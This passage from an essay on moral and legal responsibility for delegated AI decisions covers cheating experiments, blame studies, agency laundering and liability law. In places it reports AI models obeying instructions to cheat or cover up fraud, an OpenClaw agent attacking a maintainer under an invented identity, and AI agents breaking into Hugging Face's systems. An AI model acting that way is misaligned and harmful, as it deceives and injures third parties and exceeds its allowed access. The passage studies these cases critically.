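The manager can test whether the conditions hold before the launch. Green wants agencies to show that people can oversee a system effectively before the agencies start using it. The auditor's method of adding files of people the office knows to be honest would also work here, with a false flag on each file and no effect on anybody's payments. If the reviewers let 160 out of 200 such flags stand, their approval is weak evidence that a flag is correct.

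## Does delegating weaken the sense of responsibility?

A manager who expects to answer for a system's mistakes has a reason to be careful with it. That reason is much weaker if delegating a decision makes her feel that the results are no longer hers, or if everyone else blames the machine. Researchers have tested both possibilities, and their results are clearer on how delegators behave than on whom other people blame.

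### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave 597 people in the United States a chance to cheat for small sums. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program do it, and they either wrote down what it should report for each number on the die, chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on, or set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

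The table shows how many were honest, and how many would have counted as honest if everyone had chosen at random:

| How participants reported | Honest | Honest by chance |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% | almost 0% |
| By writing rules | about 75% | almost 0% |
| By choosing training examples | about 50% | 33% |
| By setting the dial | about 15% | 14% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they cheated at much the same rates.

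According to the researchers, you have to spell out the lie if you write a rule for turning a two into a six, whereas with a dial you can ask for profit and leave the lying to the program. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the study, Zoe Rahwan compares using the dial to asking someone to minimise your taxes and deliberately ignoring how they do it.

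The dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so anyone who didn't understand it and left it near the middle counted as a partial cheat. Still, the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues looked at the reported numbers instead of counting honest people. In a later experiment with the same labels, 31% of participants chose the most profitable setting and only 11% the most accurate one, while random choice would have put about 14% on each. People did favour profit, but some of the 85% can't have intended to cheat.

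That later experiment, *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people cheat less if they know exactly what the program will do. Half of the 788 participants could preview its reports for every setting. They looked at seven or eight settings on average and became better at predicting their earnings, but they asked for just as much cheating as the others. Changing the labels to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" worked much better. The average setting fell from 4.8 to 3.6 out of 7, and the most common choice switched from the most dishonest setting to the most honest one. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original study, so this isn't an independent replication.

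The result is worrying because it suggests that people can understand a system and still delegate to it carelessly. Meaningful human control requires someone who understands what the system does, and these participants understood it well enough. The manager of the hypothetical welfare office also sets something like a dial when she chooses the cut-off for fraud scores. She might set it differently if one end were labelled "more honest people without rent money" instead of "more savings", though the experiment didn't involve officials or decisions of that kind.

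### Agents that don't refuse

People can't instruct a human assistant by turning a dial, so to compare machines with humans, Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and participants didn't ask for significantly more of it from the machine. In another version, participants earned money, owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and had an agent declare their income. They intended machines to declare 83% of it and humans 85%. So people seem only slightly more tempted to cheat through a machine than through a human assistant, provided they have to put the request into words.

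Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes one participant who wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Another told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

Humans and machines differed much more in how they responded. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. A general reminder about fairness and integrity made little difference to most of the models. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the delegator's own message, but Rahwan points out that someone who wants to cheat is very unlikely to add one.

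Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones differ greatly from each other. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a simulation in which a chief executive orders an AI agent to help cover up fraud and violence. In ten runs per model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 always refused, Grok-4 refused half the time and GLM 4.7 always obeyed. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) studied AI agents working in teams and found that two Claude models never cheated. The other five cheated in 78% to 100% of cases when a teammate stayed silent, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated every time whatever the teammate did.

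A caseworker who refuses an improper order makes her manager reconsider it. An office that replaces its caseworkers with AI agents may lose this check, depending on which model it buys, and few offices are likely to consider this when choosing one.

### Accepting responsibility without acting on it

The die-roll experiments measure how people behave, which is only indirect evidence of how responsible they feel. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiment, people reported little guilt under any of the labels.

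MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* follows the philosopher Hans Jonas in separating legal and moral responsibility from the sense of responsibility, meaning the habit of thinking ahead about what one's actions may do to others. In a study of self-driving vehicles, respondents generally said they accepted responsibility while using one. But the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over. Their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over if something went wrong.

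Trusting a good system isn't irresponsible in itself, and what people intend in a survey may differ from what they do in traffic. Still, the study gives reason to doubt schemes in which someone signs to accept responsibility for a system in advance. Champagne and Tonkens expect the signature to act as a deterrent, but these respondents also accepted responsibility, and doing so didn't make those who trusted the system more watchful.

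People may sometimes delegate because they feel responsible. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* reports an experiment, not involving AI, in which participants judged displays of dots and could pass the decision to an expert. When the expert was right 90% of the time, they delegated more often if the outcome affected a group than if it affected only themselves. When the expert was right 70% of the time, there was no such difference. If officials behave the same way, the conscientious ones could be the quickest to hand over decisions to a system with a good record. That isn't necessarily bad for the people affected, but it would be a mistake to assume that everyone who delegates is trying to avoid blame.

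### Whom people blame

Studies of blame mostly ask people to judge a short story. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had British and American participants read about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts, and varied how much of the plan came from the user. Participants then rated the blame that each deserved from 0 to 100:

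| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI seeks power and decides to hack for money | 49 | 73 |

The user gets much less blame when the AI chooses the means. Carro and Lagnado attribute this mainly to the AI's greater autonomy, but only the first user asked for a crime, which would be a good reason to blame that user more anyway. The AI is considerably more independent in the third story than in the second, yet the ratings hardly change, so autonomy alone may matter less than the first two rows suggest.

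When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, participants gave the human a blame score of 94 and the AI 26. They blamed a human about 20 points more than a machine for the same choice.

Another experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company released the system even though its tests had shown it could attack banks. In the other, it never ran the tests. Participants considered the developer an important cause of the theft in both versions. Their ratings of the AI barely changed, but their ratings of the user fell, especially when the user had only asked for money. Ratings of that user fell even though he or she now also left the AI unsupervised.

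The final experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user who asked for money dropped from 50 to 28, even though the user did the same thing as before. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they didn't have to take blame from one to give it to another, but they seem to have done something like that anyway. A manager who can point to a long list of suppliers may therefore look less guilty for the same actions.

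Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found an effect in the other direction. In four studies, about 1,800 people considered a mistake, such as discrimination against applicants, by a two-member lending team at a bank, without being told which member was at fault. They held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another human, by 7 to 14 points out of 100, even when they had to imagine being that human. The researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

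Nyilasy and colleagues attribute their results to a belief that the AI has little autonomy, which may be why they differ from Carro and Lagnado's. An AI system in a lending team sounds like software that does what the bank set it up to do, whereas the AI in the hacking story chooses to commit a crime that nobody ordered.

Two other experiments also gave mixed results. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) suggests that people judge a delegator more leniently after a bad outcome if she delegated to a machine instead of a person. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026), Niszczota and Antoniou asked British participants to rate the appropriateness of different ways of splitting £10 between two people. Overall, participants rated the splits as less appropriate when a language model made them on somebody's behalf than when that person made them.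 However, participants were rating the splits, and might still have judged the person who delegated leniently.

Blame may also be a poor measure of whether delegating weakens the sense of responsibility. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, the bail study from 2021, asked two groups of 200 people about eight senses of responsibility. Participants blamed AI systems and humans about equally for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions. But they gave humans considerably more forward-looking responsibility, such as the duty to protect a defendant's rights. Apparently, people can blame a machine for a harm and still think a human should have prevented it.

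### What these opinions can settle

Experiments can show whether people who delegate accept responsibility and whom others hold responsible, but not whether those judgments are right. Even if everybody blamed the fraud model for an eviction, the manager would still have chosen the model and let it stop payments.

Da Silva defines a responsibility gap partly by strong intuitions that somebody must be responsible, so evidence about how reliable such intuitions are indirectly affects the philosophical argument. When people excuse a user because the story mentions two pieces of software instead of one, their intuition doesn't seem very reliable. It may still have practical effects because, as Carro and Lagnado note, decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense.

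The findings on cheating also make it harder for developers to claim ignorance. Since 2025, a company that sells tax software with a "maximize refund" setting has had a weaker excuse if it says it never expected customers to use the setting to cheat. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, Nils Köbis puts some of the responsibility on users who encourage dishonesty and some on developers who leave out safeguards. He also wants limits on vague, goal-only instructions in areas such as finance, healthcare and law enforcement. A log of instructions wouldn't be enough, because, as Rahwan says, a request to maximise profit could be innocent or a hint to cheat.

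### Agency laundering

If people blame machines that seem to act independently, a delegator has an incentive to make her system seem independent. Doing so is one form of what Rubel, Castro and Pham call agency laundering in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). They compare it to money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the income of a legal business.

Their simplest example doesn't involve a computer. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it, but she doesn't want to face the colleagues who teach it. She appoints a committee of people who she knows will vote to abolish it. When the colleagues complain, she says that it was the committee's decision. On Rubel and colleagues' definition, someone launders her agency if:

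1. she is morally responsible for some area of decisions;
2. she makes sure that another person, process or machine helps to cause what happens there;
3. she says or implies that this process has qualities such as neutrality or reliability;
4. this hides how much she herself contributed;
5. as a result, she doesn't properly account for things she is responsible for.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Suppose the head of department appoints a proper committee because she believes in letting colleagues decide together, although she can guess how it will vote. She then owes people an explanation only for setting up the committee, and she can give it truthfully.

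Rubel and colleagues consider Facebook a clear case of laundering. In 2017, journalists found that its automated advertising system let them aim advertisements at people in a category called "Jew hater". The company replied that algorithms had generated the categories, and that it had "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". That reply was probably true, but it didn't explain why Facebook had built a system that sold such categories with so little human checking. Laundering is a separate wrong from the harm, and someone can commit it even if the decision behind it was acceptable.

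The best-known British example is Prime Minister Boris Johnson's remark to pupils on 26 August 2020 that their grades had been "almost derailed by a mutant algorithm", as reported in Tes' *PM blames grading crisis on ‘mutant algorithm’* (2020). The pandemic had prevented pupils from sitting their exams, so exam boards had used an algorithm to standardise the grades that schools proposed. By then, after widespread criticism, ministers had let the schools' grades stand.

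BBC News' *A-levels and GCSEs* describes the exam algorithm as "a maths calculation", and Schools Week's *Boris Johnson claims exams fiasco has been ‘sorted out’* reports that its design followed government instructions. It therefore had more in common with the AI that hacks banks on its user's orders than with the one that decides to do so itself. Johnson's word "mutant" suggested the opposite, because a mutant is something that has changed without anyone intending it.

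The remark was probably an attempt at agency laundering that largely failed. It doesn't fit the definition perfectly, because launderers usually praise the process they hide behind, whereas Johnson insulted it. It also did little to hide the government's responsibility, because everyone had just watched ministers reverse the policy. The National Education Union immediately accused Johnson of trying to "idly shrug away a disaster that his own government created".

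The top civil servant at the Department for Education lost his job over the affair, and The London Economic reports that Sally Collier, the head of the exams regulator, resigned. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, denied forcing her out. The prime minister's explanation didn't mention any human, which makes it different from a moral crumple zone, where the nearest human absorbs the blame.

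### Accountability sinks

An "accountability sink" is an arrangement that absorbs blame so that nobody has to answer for a decision, whereas laundering is something a person does. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) takes the term "accountability sink" from the writer Dan Davies. The sink could be a black-box algorithm or a thick layer of bureaucracy. If the welfare office's letters say only that "the system" has stopped a payment, and its telephone staff can't change or explain the decision, recipients have nobody to hold to account. The arrangement can continue long after the people who set it up have left.

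Nguyen and colleagues looked for conditions under which accountability is impossible, however hard people try. They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 were technical, seven legal and seven concerned with AI's social side. Two themes came up only in the interviews. Some practitioners asserted that certain actors can't be sanctioned, and some had little awareness of accountability standards or contact with them. The second theme is part of what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the active responsibility gap. The sample came from LinkedIn and personal contacts, so we can't infer from it how common either attitude is.

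The researchers then applied their list of 20 conditions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of them. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person who ran it.

"Impossible" is a strong word for what Nguyen and colleagues mean, which is that accountability can't exist under the current arrangement. They accept that changing the arrangement may make it possible. The maintainer had nobody to ask for an explanation because whoever ran the agent hadn't put a real name to it.

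## Who is liable after harm

A court can order someone to pay for a harm without finding anyone to blame. But the victim is compensated only if the law covers her kind of loss and she can prove her case, and both conditions can be hard to meet when a model made the decision. If she is compensated, perhaps it doesn't matter much whether anyone could have foreseen what the system did.

### One refused applicant

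Suppose Nina, an experienced bookkeeper, applies to a haulage company that screens applicants with a self-learning system. The system has learned to mark down people with long gaps in their employment, and Nina has one because of cancer treatment. She gets a rejection email four minutes after applying. She finds a similar job five months later, having lost €15,000 in wages.

Under fault liability, Nina has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. The haulage company may well be at fault if it never checked how the system treats people who have been ill. But Nina can't see what it checked, and if its checks were competent, she gets nothing. Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. She might do better under discrimination law, which often doesn't require proof of intent.

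Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Legislators have mostly reserved strict liability for special dangers, such as nuclear accidents. Even if it applied to hiring, Nina would have to show that the refusal was the reason she didn't get the job. With 80 applicants for one post, a better applicant may have been chosen over her anyway.

Modern product liability is strict liability for the makers of defective products, so Nina would claim against the software company. She would have to show that the software was defective and caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. In the European Union, however, such a claim doesn't cover wages someone loses merely because a company turned them down.

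Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that another committed while working for it. If a recruiter had rejected Nina's application because of her illness, the haulage company would normally have to pay, even if it had trained the recruiter well. A model isn't an employee and can't breach a duty, so strictly speaking there is no wrong for the company to be liable for. A court could reach the same result by treating the model's output as the haulage company's own act, or by treating the software company as acting on its behalf. Cases in Canada and California have tested these two approaches.

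### What each rule gives a company reason to do

Liability also affects what companies do before anyone is harmed. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, says that liability gives injured people some recourse and that the risk of having to pay makes others act reasonably.

Suppose the haulage company gets 10,000 applications a year, and each wrong refusal costs the applicant €2,000 on average. The company can do nothing, test the system before using it, or test it and also have someone review every refusal. Assume that a court would count only the last option as reasonable care, and that one wrongly refused applicant in ten can prove her case:

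| Care taken | Cost of care | Wrong refusals | Harm to applicants | Company's total cost if it pays for all harm | Company's total cost if it pays only for proven fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 300 | €600,000 | €600,000 | €60,000 |
| Test | €50,000 | 150 | €300,000 | €350,000 | €80,000 |
| Test and review | €150,000 | 60 | €120,000 | €270,000 | €150,000 |

A company will test and review if it must pay for all harm, because doing so costs it the least. If it pays only for proven fault, it will do neither, and 240 more people will be wrongly refused each year.

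Fault liability works better if more people can prove their cases. Once more than one in six can, testing costs the company less than doing nothing, and once more than one in three can, the company will also review refusals. Both rules then lead to the same amount of care, but under fault liability the 60 people whom a careful company still wrongly refuses bear their own losses. Access to evidence can therefore matter as much as the choice of rule.

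Making a company pay for all its software's mistakes can also lead to more people being wrongly refused. Suppose the software saves €200,000 a year in recruiters' time, and the recruiters would wrongly refuse 200 people, who could almost never prove it. If the company must pay for all the software's mistakes but not for its recruiters', the software costs it €270,000 and saves only €200,000. It will keep the recruiters, and 140 more people will be wrongly refused than if it had used the software carefully. The problem disappears if the company has to pay for its recruiters' mistakes on the same terms. The case for strict liability for automated decisions therefore depends on what the company would do instead, and who would pay for mistakes then.

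These incentives are weaker in a public office, because taxpayers pay the compensation. Robodebt's second settlement came more than ten years after the scheme began. A manager trying to save staff time this year has little reason to worry about compensation that somebody else will pay in a decade.

### The plea that the system decided

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of getting their ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow this, and Air Canada refused a refund. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

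Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, remarked that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The California Senate committee's analysis and the news report it quotes both attribute these words to the airline, but they are Rivers's paraphrase. The airline's actual argument is also odd, because it would excuse a company even for what its human staff tell customers.

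Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Air Canada never explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Liability was based on fault, so the decision doesn't make companies liable for every mistake a chatbot makes. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence. In a message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* to a legal mailing list, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem.

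California has since barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026 and better known as AB 316, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. The law is preventive, since the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had ever succeeded with this argument.

The industry association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about the AI system. The final text still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. One supporter pointed out that the bill doesn't make a victim's case easier to prove.

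AB 316 leaves much of Matthias's argument available in court. A developer can't defend itself by saying that its robot acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the robot did. If the victim has to prove negligence, that argument may be enough to defeat her claim. But the developer would have to explain what it tested and why the tests didn't reveal the danger, which is much closer to what a delegator owes people.

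### Suing the company that made the software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that he sued Workday in February 2023 and didn't name any employer as a defendant.

American employment discrimination law covers an employer and "any agent" of the employer. An agent in this legal sense is someone who acts on another's behalf and under that person's control. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. He alleged that its software took part in hiring by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet, whose maker wouldn't be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over forty. She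 dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept the claims that the software disproportionately excluded some groups, regardless of intent.

*Can AI Discriminate?* describes a hypothetical case that Lin put to the parties before the hearing. A software company sells a tool that it knows will exclude graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know. Lin asked whether anyone would be liable if Workday's reading of the law were right. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports the same concern in her ruling, that employers could hand decisions to outside tools and leave applicants with little recourse. Under Workday's reading, this gap in liability would arise whether or not the tool used machine learning, because the law would cover only the employers, who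 didn't know about the exclusion.

Chang argues that Workday can be acting under employers' control even if they don't control its software and can't inspect its rules. In Chang's view, an employer needs only the right to control Workday, even if it seldom uses that right. Employers can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override individual rejections. Defenders of meaningful human control would want much more than that before they said that anyone was in control, but it may be enough for legal agency, where the only question is whether one party was working for the other.

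This differs from vicarious liability, under which the employer would pay for Workday's wrong. If Mobley's theory is right, Workday is liable for its own acts, and the employers can be liable too. Lin confirmed the first point under Californian law on 22 June 2026. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she rejected the argument that Workday's liability must depend on its customers'. She also allowed a plaintiff to argue, much as Nina would, that hiring tools can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out because of them.

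In May 2025, Lin let the case's age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, after Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. On 6 July 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal mid-case against a ruling that job applicants can bring age discrimination claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone, and Chang thinks that decision could take a few more years.

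Chang would extend the theory to software that only makes recommendations, if recruiters almost never override them. This fits the evidence that human reviewers often change little. But it makes a software company's liability depend on how carefully its customers' recruiters work, which the company may not be able to see. The company could be an agent of one employer but only a toolmaker for another, even though both use the same product. However, Chang points out that contracts between software companies and employers already settle who ultimately pays. A software company could charge customers more, or demand records from them, if they approve everything it recommends.

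Chang's theory wouldn't apply to a company that only publishes a model for others to download, because that company hasn't agreed to act for anyone. If the haulage company had downloaded a free model and run it itself, Nina could sue only the haulage company.

AI agents will make such questions harder, because several companies may supply parts of one agent and none of them chooses its individual steps. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that whoever accepts a service is responsible for relying on it. The language model's supplier is then responsible for how the model responds to a request, the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for what the agent does with the response, and users take on much of the risk when they accept the terms and conditions. This might settle a dispute between the owner and a supplier, but not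 what either of them owes to someone like Nina, who accepted no terms and may not know that an agent was involved. Burgess also suggests that people might eventually treat a very complex agent as responsible itself, but a victim would then again need to find out whether the agent has any money.

### European rules for products that learn

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even when they are not at fault. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that date one day earlier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A directive by itself generally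 gives people no claim against a private company, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the new rights.

Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the developer's servers. Its developer counts as the manufacturer, as does a company that sells someone else's product under its own name. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

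The directive covers the case that worried Matthias. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Listing every conceivable side effect doesn't remove that liability, because a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. The manufacturer also remains liable for as long as it controls the updates or the learning, whereas Matthias had supposed that it hands over control along with the operating manual. The Council of the EU's text explicitly includes defects that arise later from machine-learning algorithms.

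If continued learning changes a product substantially, the result legally counts as a new product that entered service when the change happened. Anyone other than the manufacturer who makes such a change outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as the manufacturer of the modified product. A care home that retrained its lifting robots on its own residents without the developer's involvement might therefore take on the developer's liability, so it would have a good reason to ask the developer first.

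Porter's resident, whose shoulders and wrists the robot wrenched, would have a fairly strong claim. He suffered a physical injury, the product caused it, and he wouldn't have to show that the developers had been careless. He would still have to prove that the robot was defective, and the directive helps him in several ways:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand, while protecting trade secrets.
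- If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court should presume that the product was defective.
- The court should presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product lacks records of its operation that the law requires.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, he needs to show only that a defect was likely. He doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

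The manufacturer can contest each of these presumptions. It also avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control, and this defence brings back part of the old problem. The standard is demanding because what the manufacturer itself knew doesn't matter. But a manufacturer might meet it for a robot that learned something strange from one resident and a lawnmower. It isn't obvious how courts will reconcile this defence with the principle that manufacturers answer for their products' unexpected behaviour.

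### Losses outside the directive

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction of data. Personal injury includes psychological harm certified by a doctor, and compensation can include income lost because of an injury. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasions of privacy on their own. Nina therefore gets no compensation under it. An honest benefits recipient who loses her rent money gets none either, unless perhaps the experience makes her ill and she can show that defective software caused the illness.

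So the law compensates people most readily where blame is hardest to assign. A manufacturer may have to pay when its robot injures someone in a way nobody imagined. The users of a screening system can calculate in advance how many mistakes it will make, yet the people it wrongly refuses have to rely on national law about negligence, discrimination or unlawful official decisions. Two reasons for this difference are that courts can verify a broken wrist more easily than a lost opportunity, and that one bad model could produce an enormous number of small financial claims. But those are also the claims a company could most easily have predicted and insured against.

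People who use AI agents have a similar problem. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and that the directive makes sellers of agents liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped Nina more. It would have kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. It also covered more than physical harm. It would have increased the share of the haulage company's applicants who could prove their cases. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

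Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a European Parliament debate in October in which Socialists and Greens demanded new liability rules for AI. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, said that when a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". The comparison is a little misleading, because the revised directive already covers software that burns down a house just as it covers a charger that does, but protection is missing for people like Nina. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mostly regulates how companies build and use AI systems, and a fine for breaking its rules doesn't compensate a refused applicant.

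Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development. The Product Liability Directive doesn't, because it applies only once a product has reached the market or entered service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, says that recent incidents involving AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm before a commercial launch. In summer 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed compensation under the directive in any case, because only individual people can.

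### Records that nobody kept

A right to evidence helps only if the evidence exists. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis by Jankov and Piernot for the IAPP (a professional association for privacy and AI governance), argues that the organisation with a legal duty to explain a decision often can't reconstruct it. One decision may depend on a model, data and settings that several companies control. The user's own records typically show what went into the AI service and what came out, but not which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, or where the cut-off was.

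Suppose Nina challenges her rejection in October, six months after she applied. The haulage company has her application and the rejection. The software company has updated the model twice since April and kept no copy of the version that rejected her. If an expert now submits the same application, the new model may accept or reject it, but neither result would prove that the old model was biased.

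A court can make a company hand over or compile the records it has, but it can't make anyone reconstruct a model that no longer exists. The haulage company could have avoided this problem by requiring the software company to keep each version, with its settings and a log of changes, for as long as applicants can sue. Keeping these records costs money, and a company that pays only for proven fault has a reason not to keep them, since missing records make fault harder to prove. A rule that counts missing records against the company reverses that incentive. The Product Liability Directive has such a rule for products that the law already requires to keep logs, but Nina can't use it because the Directive doesn't cover her loss.

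Missing records affect explanations as well as money. A manager who can't find out which model rejected Nina can still explain why the company bought the software and how it tested it, but not what happened to Nina.

### What compensation leaves unsettled

If the haulage company pays Nina €15,000, it has compensated her for her lost wages. It may still owe her something, depending on why it paid. An insurer might have settled because a trial would have cost more, without anyone at the company reading her application, and the person who chose the software may never hear about the settlement.

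Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, so they don't need to find out what the company did. Fault liability is worse at getting people paid, but it forces a court to examine the defendant's conduct. Jake Moffatt won only C$812.02, but Rivers gave nine pages of reasons, which considered the airline's explanations one by one and found them inadequate. The Robodebt claimants won far more, but because they settled, no court ruled on what the officials had known.

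Compensation therefore settles who pays but leaves most of the question of moral responsibility open. It doesn't show that anyone deserved blame, and if strict moral answerability is right, the company also owes Nina an explanation. Legislators could require a company both to pay without proof of fault and to give its reasons in writing. Those reasons would be useful to Nina because her next employer may use the same software, and the €15,000 won't stop it from marking her down again.

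## Which public decisions may be delegated, and on what terms

Nina can apply to another company, perhaps one whose recruiters still read applications. But someone who receives benefits from the hypothetical welfare office can't take her claim elsewhere, so if she distrusts the fraud model, her only option is to give up the money.

The office also has only the power that a parliament gave it by law. Officials may grant and stop payments only for the purposes and on the grounds in that law. A landlord might turn a tenant away because he dislikes her shoes, but an official who stopped a payment for that reason would be acting unlawfully, even if the recipient later turned out to be a fraudster. The office therefore owes people a reason that the law recognises, because without one they can't check whether it used its power properly.

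Some people conclude that humans must make certain public decisions, however good machines become. Others would let a public body delegate almost any decision, but under much stricter conditions than a private company would face.

### Decisions that should stay human

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, discusses a question he attributes to John McCarthy: what does a judge know that we can't tell a computer? Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene. He allowed that computers might become intelligent, but thought human concerns would always be foreign to them because their intelligence wouldn't come from living a human life. He thought we shouldn't give computers tasks that demand wisdom while we have no way of making them wise.

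Today's language models challenge this argument somewhat, because one might discuss a recipient's troubles more patiently than a tired caseworker would. But Weizenbaum asked what computers ought to do, and skill at conversation doesn't answer that question.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. Their argument rests on equal standing and doesn't depend on what machines understand. A judge could one day stand trial, and a caseworker could lose her job and have to claim benefits. A model will never be in either position, so on this view something would be missing even if it reached the same verdicts. A caseworker with a secure job is unlikely to need benefits, but she can at least imagine having no money for the rent.

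Mercy is also hard to delegate. Suppose a recipient didn't report a week of casual work because her mother was dying. The model correctly flags her, and the office has legal grounds to act. A caseworker with some discretion might only give her a warning. A developer could train the model to be lenient with the recently bereaved, but that would be another rule, and other recipients will have reasons that nobody thought to include.

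Under UNESCO's non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which 193 countries adopted, humans may choose to hand over control in limited contexts but should make the final decision when the effects are hard to reverse or may involve life and death. German law sets the limit by the kind of decision rather than by the stakes. Since 2017, the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only if a law permits them and they involve no discretion or margin of judgment. A computer can therefore calculate a fixed allowance from someone's age and number of children, but deciding whether to suspend a payment on suspicion often involves discretion.

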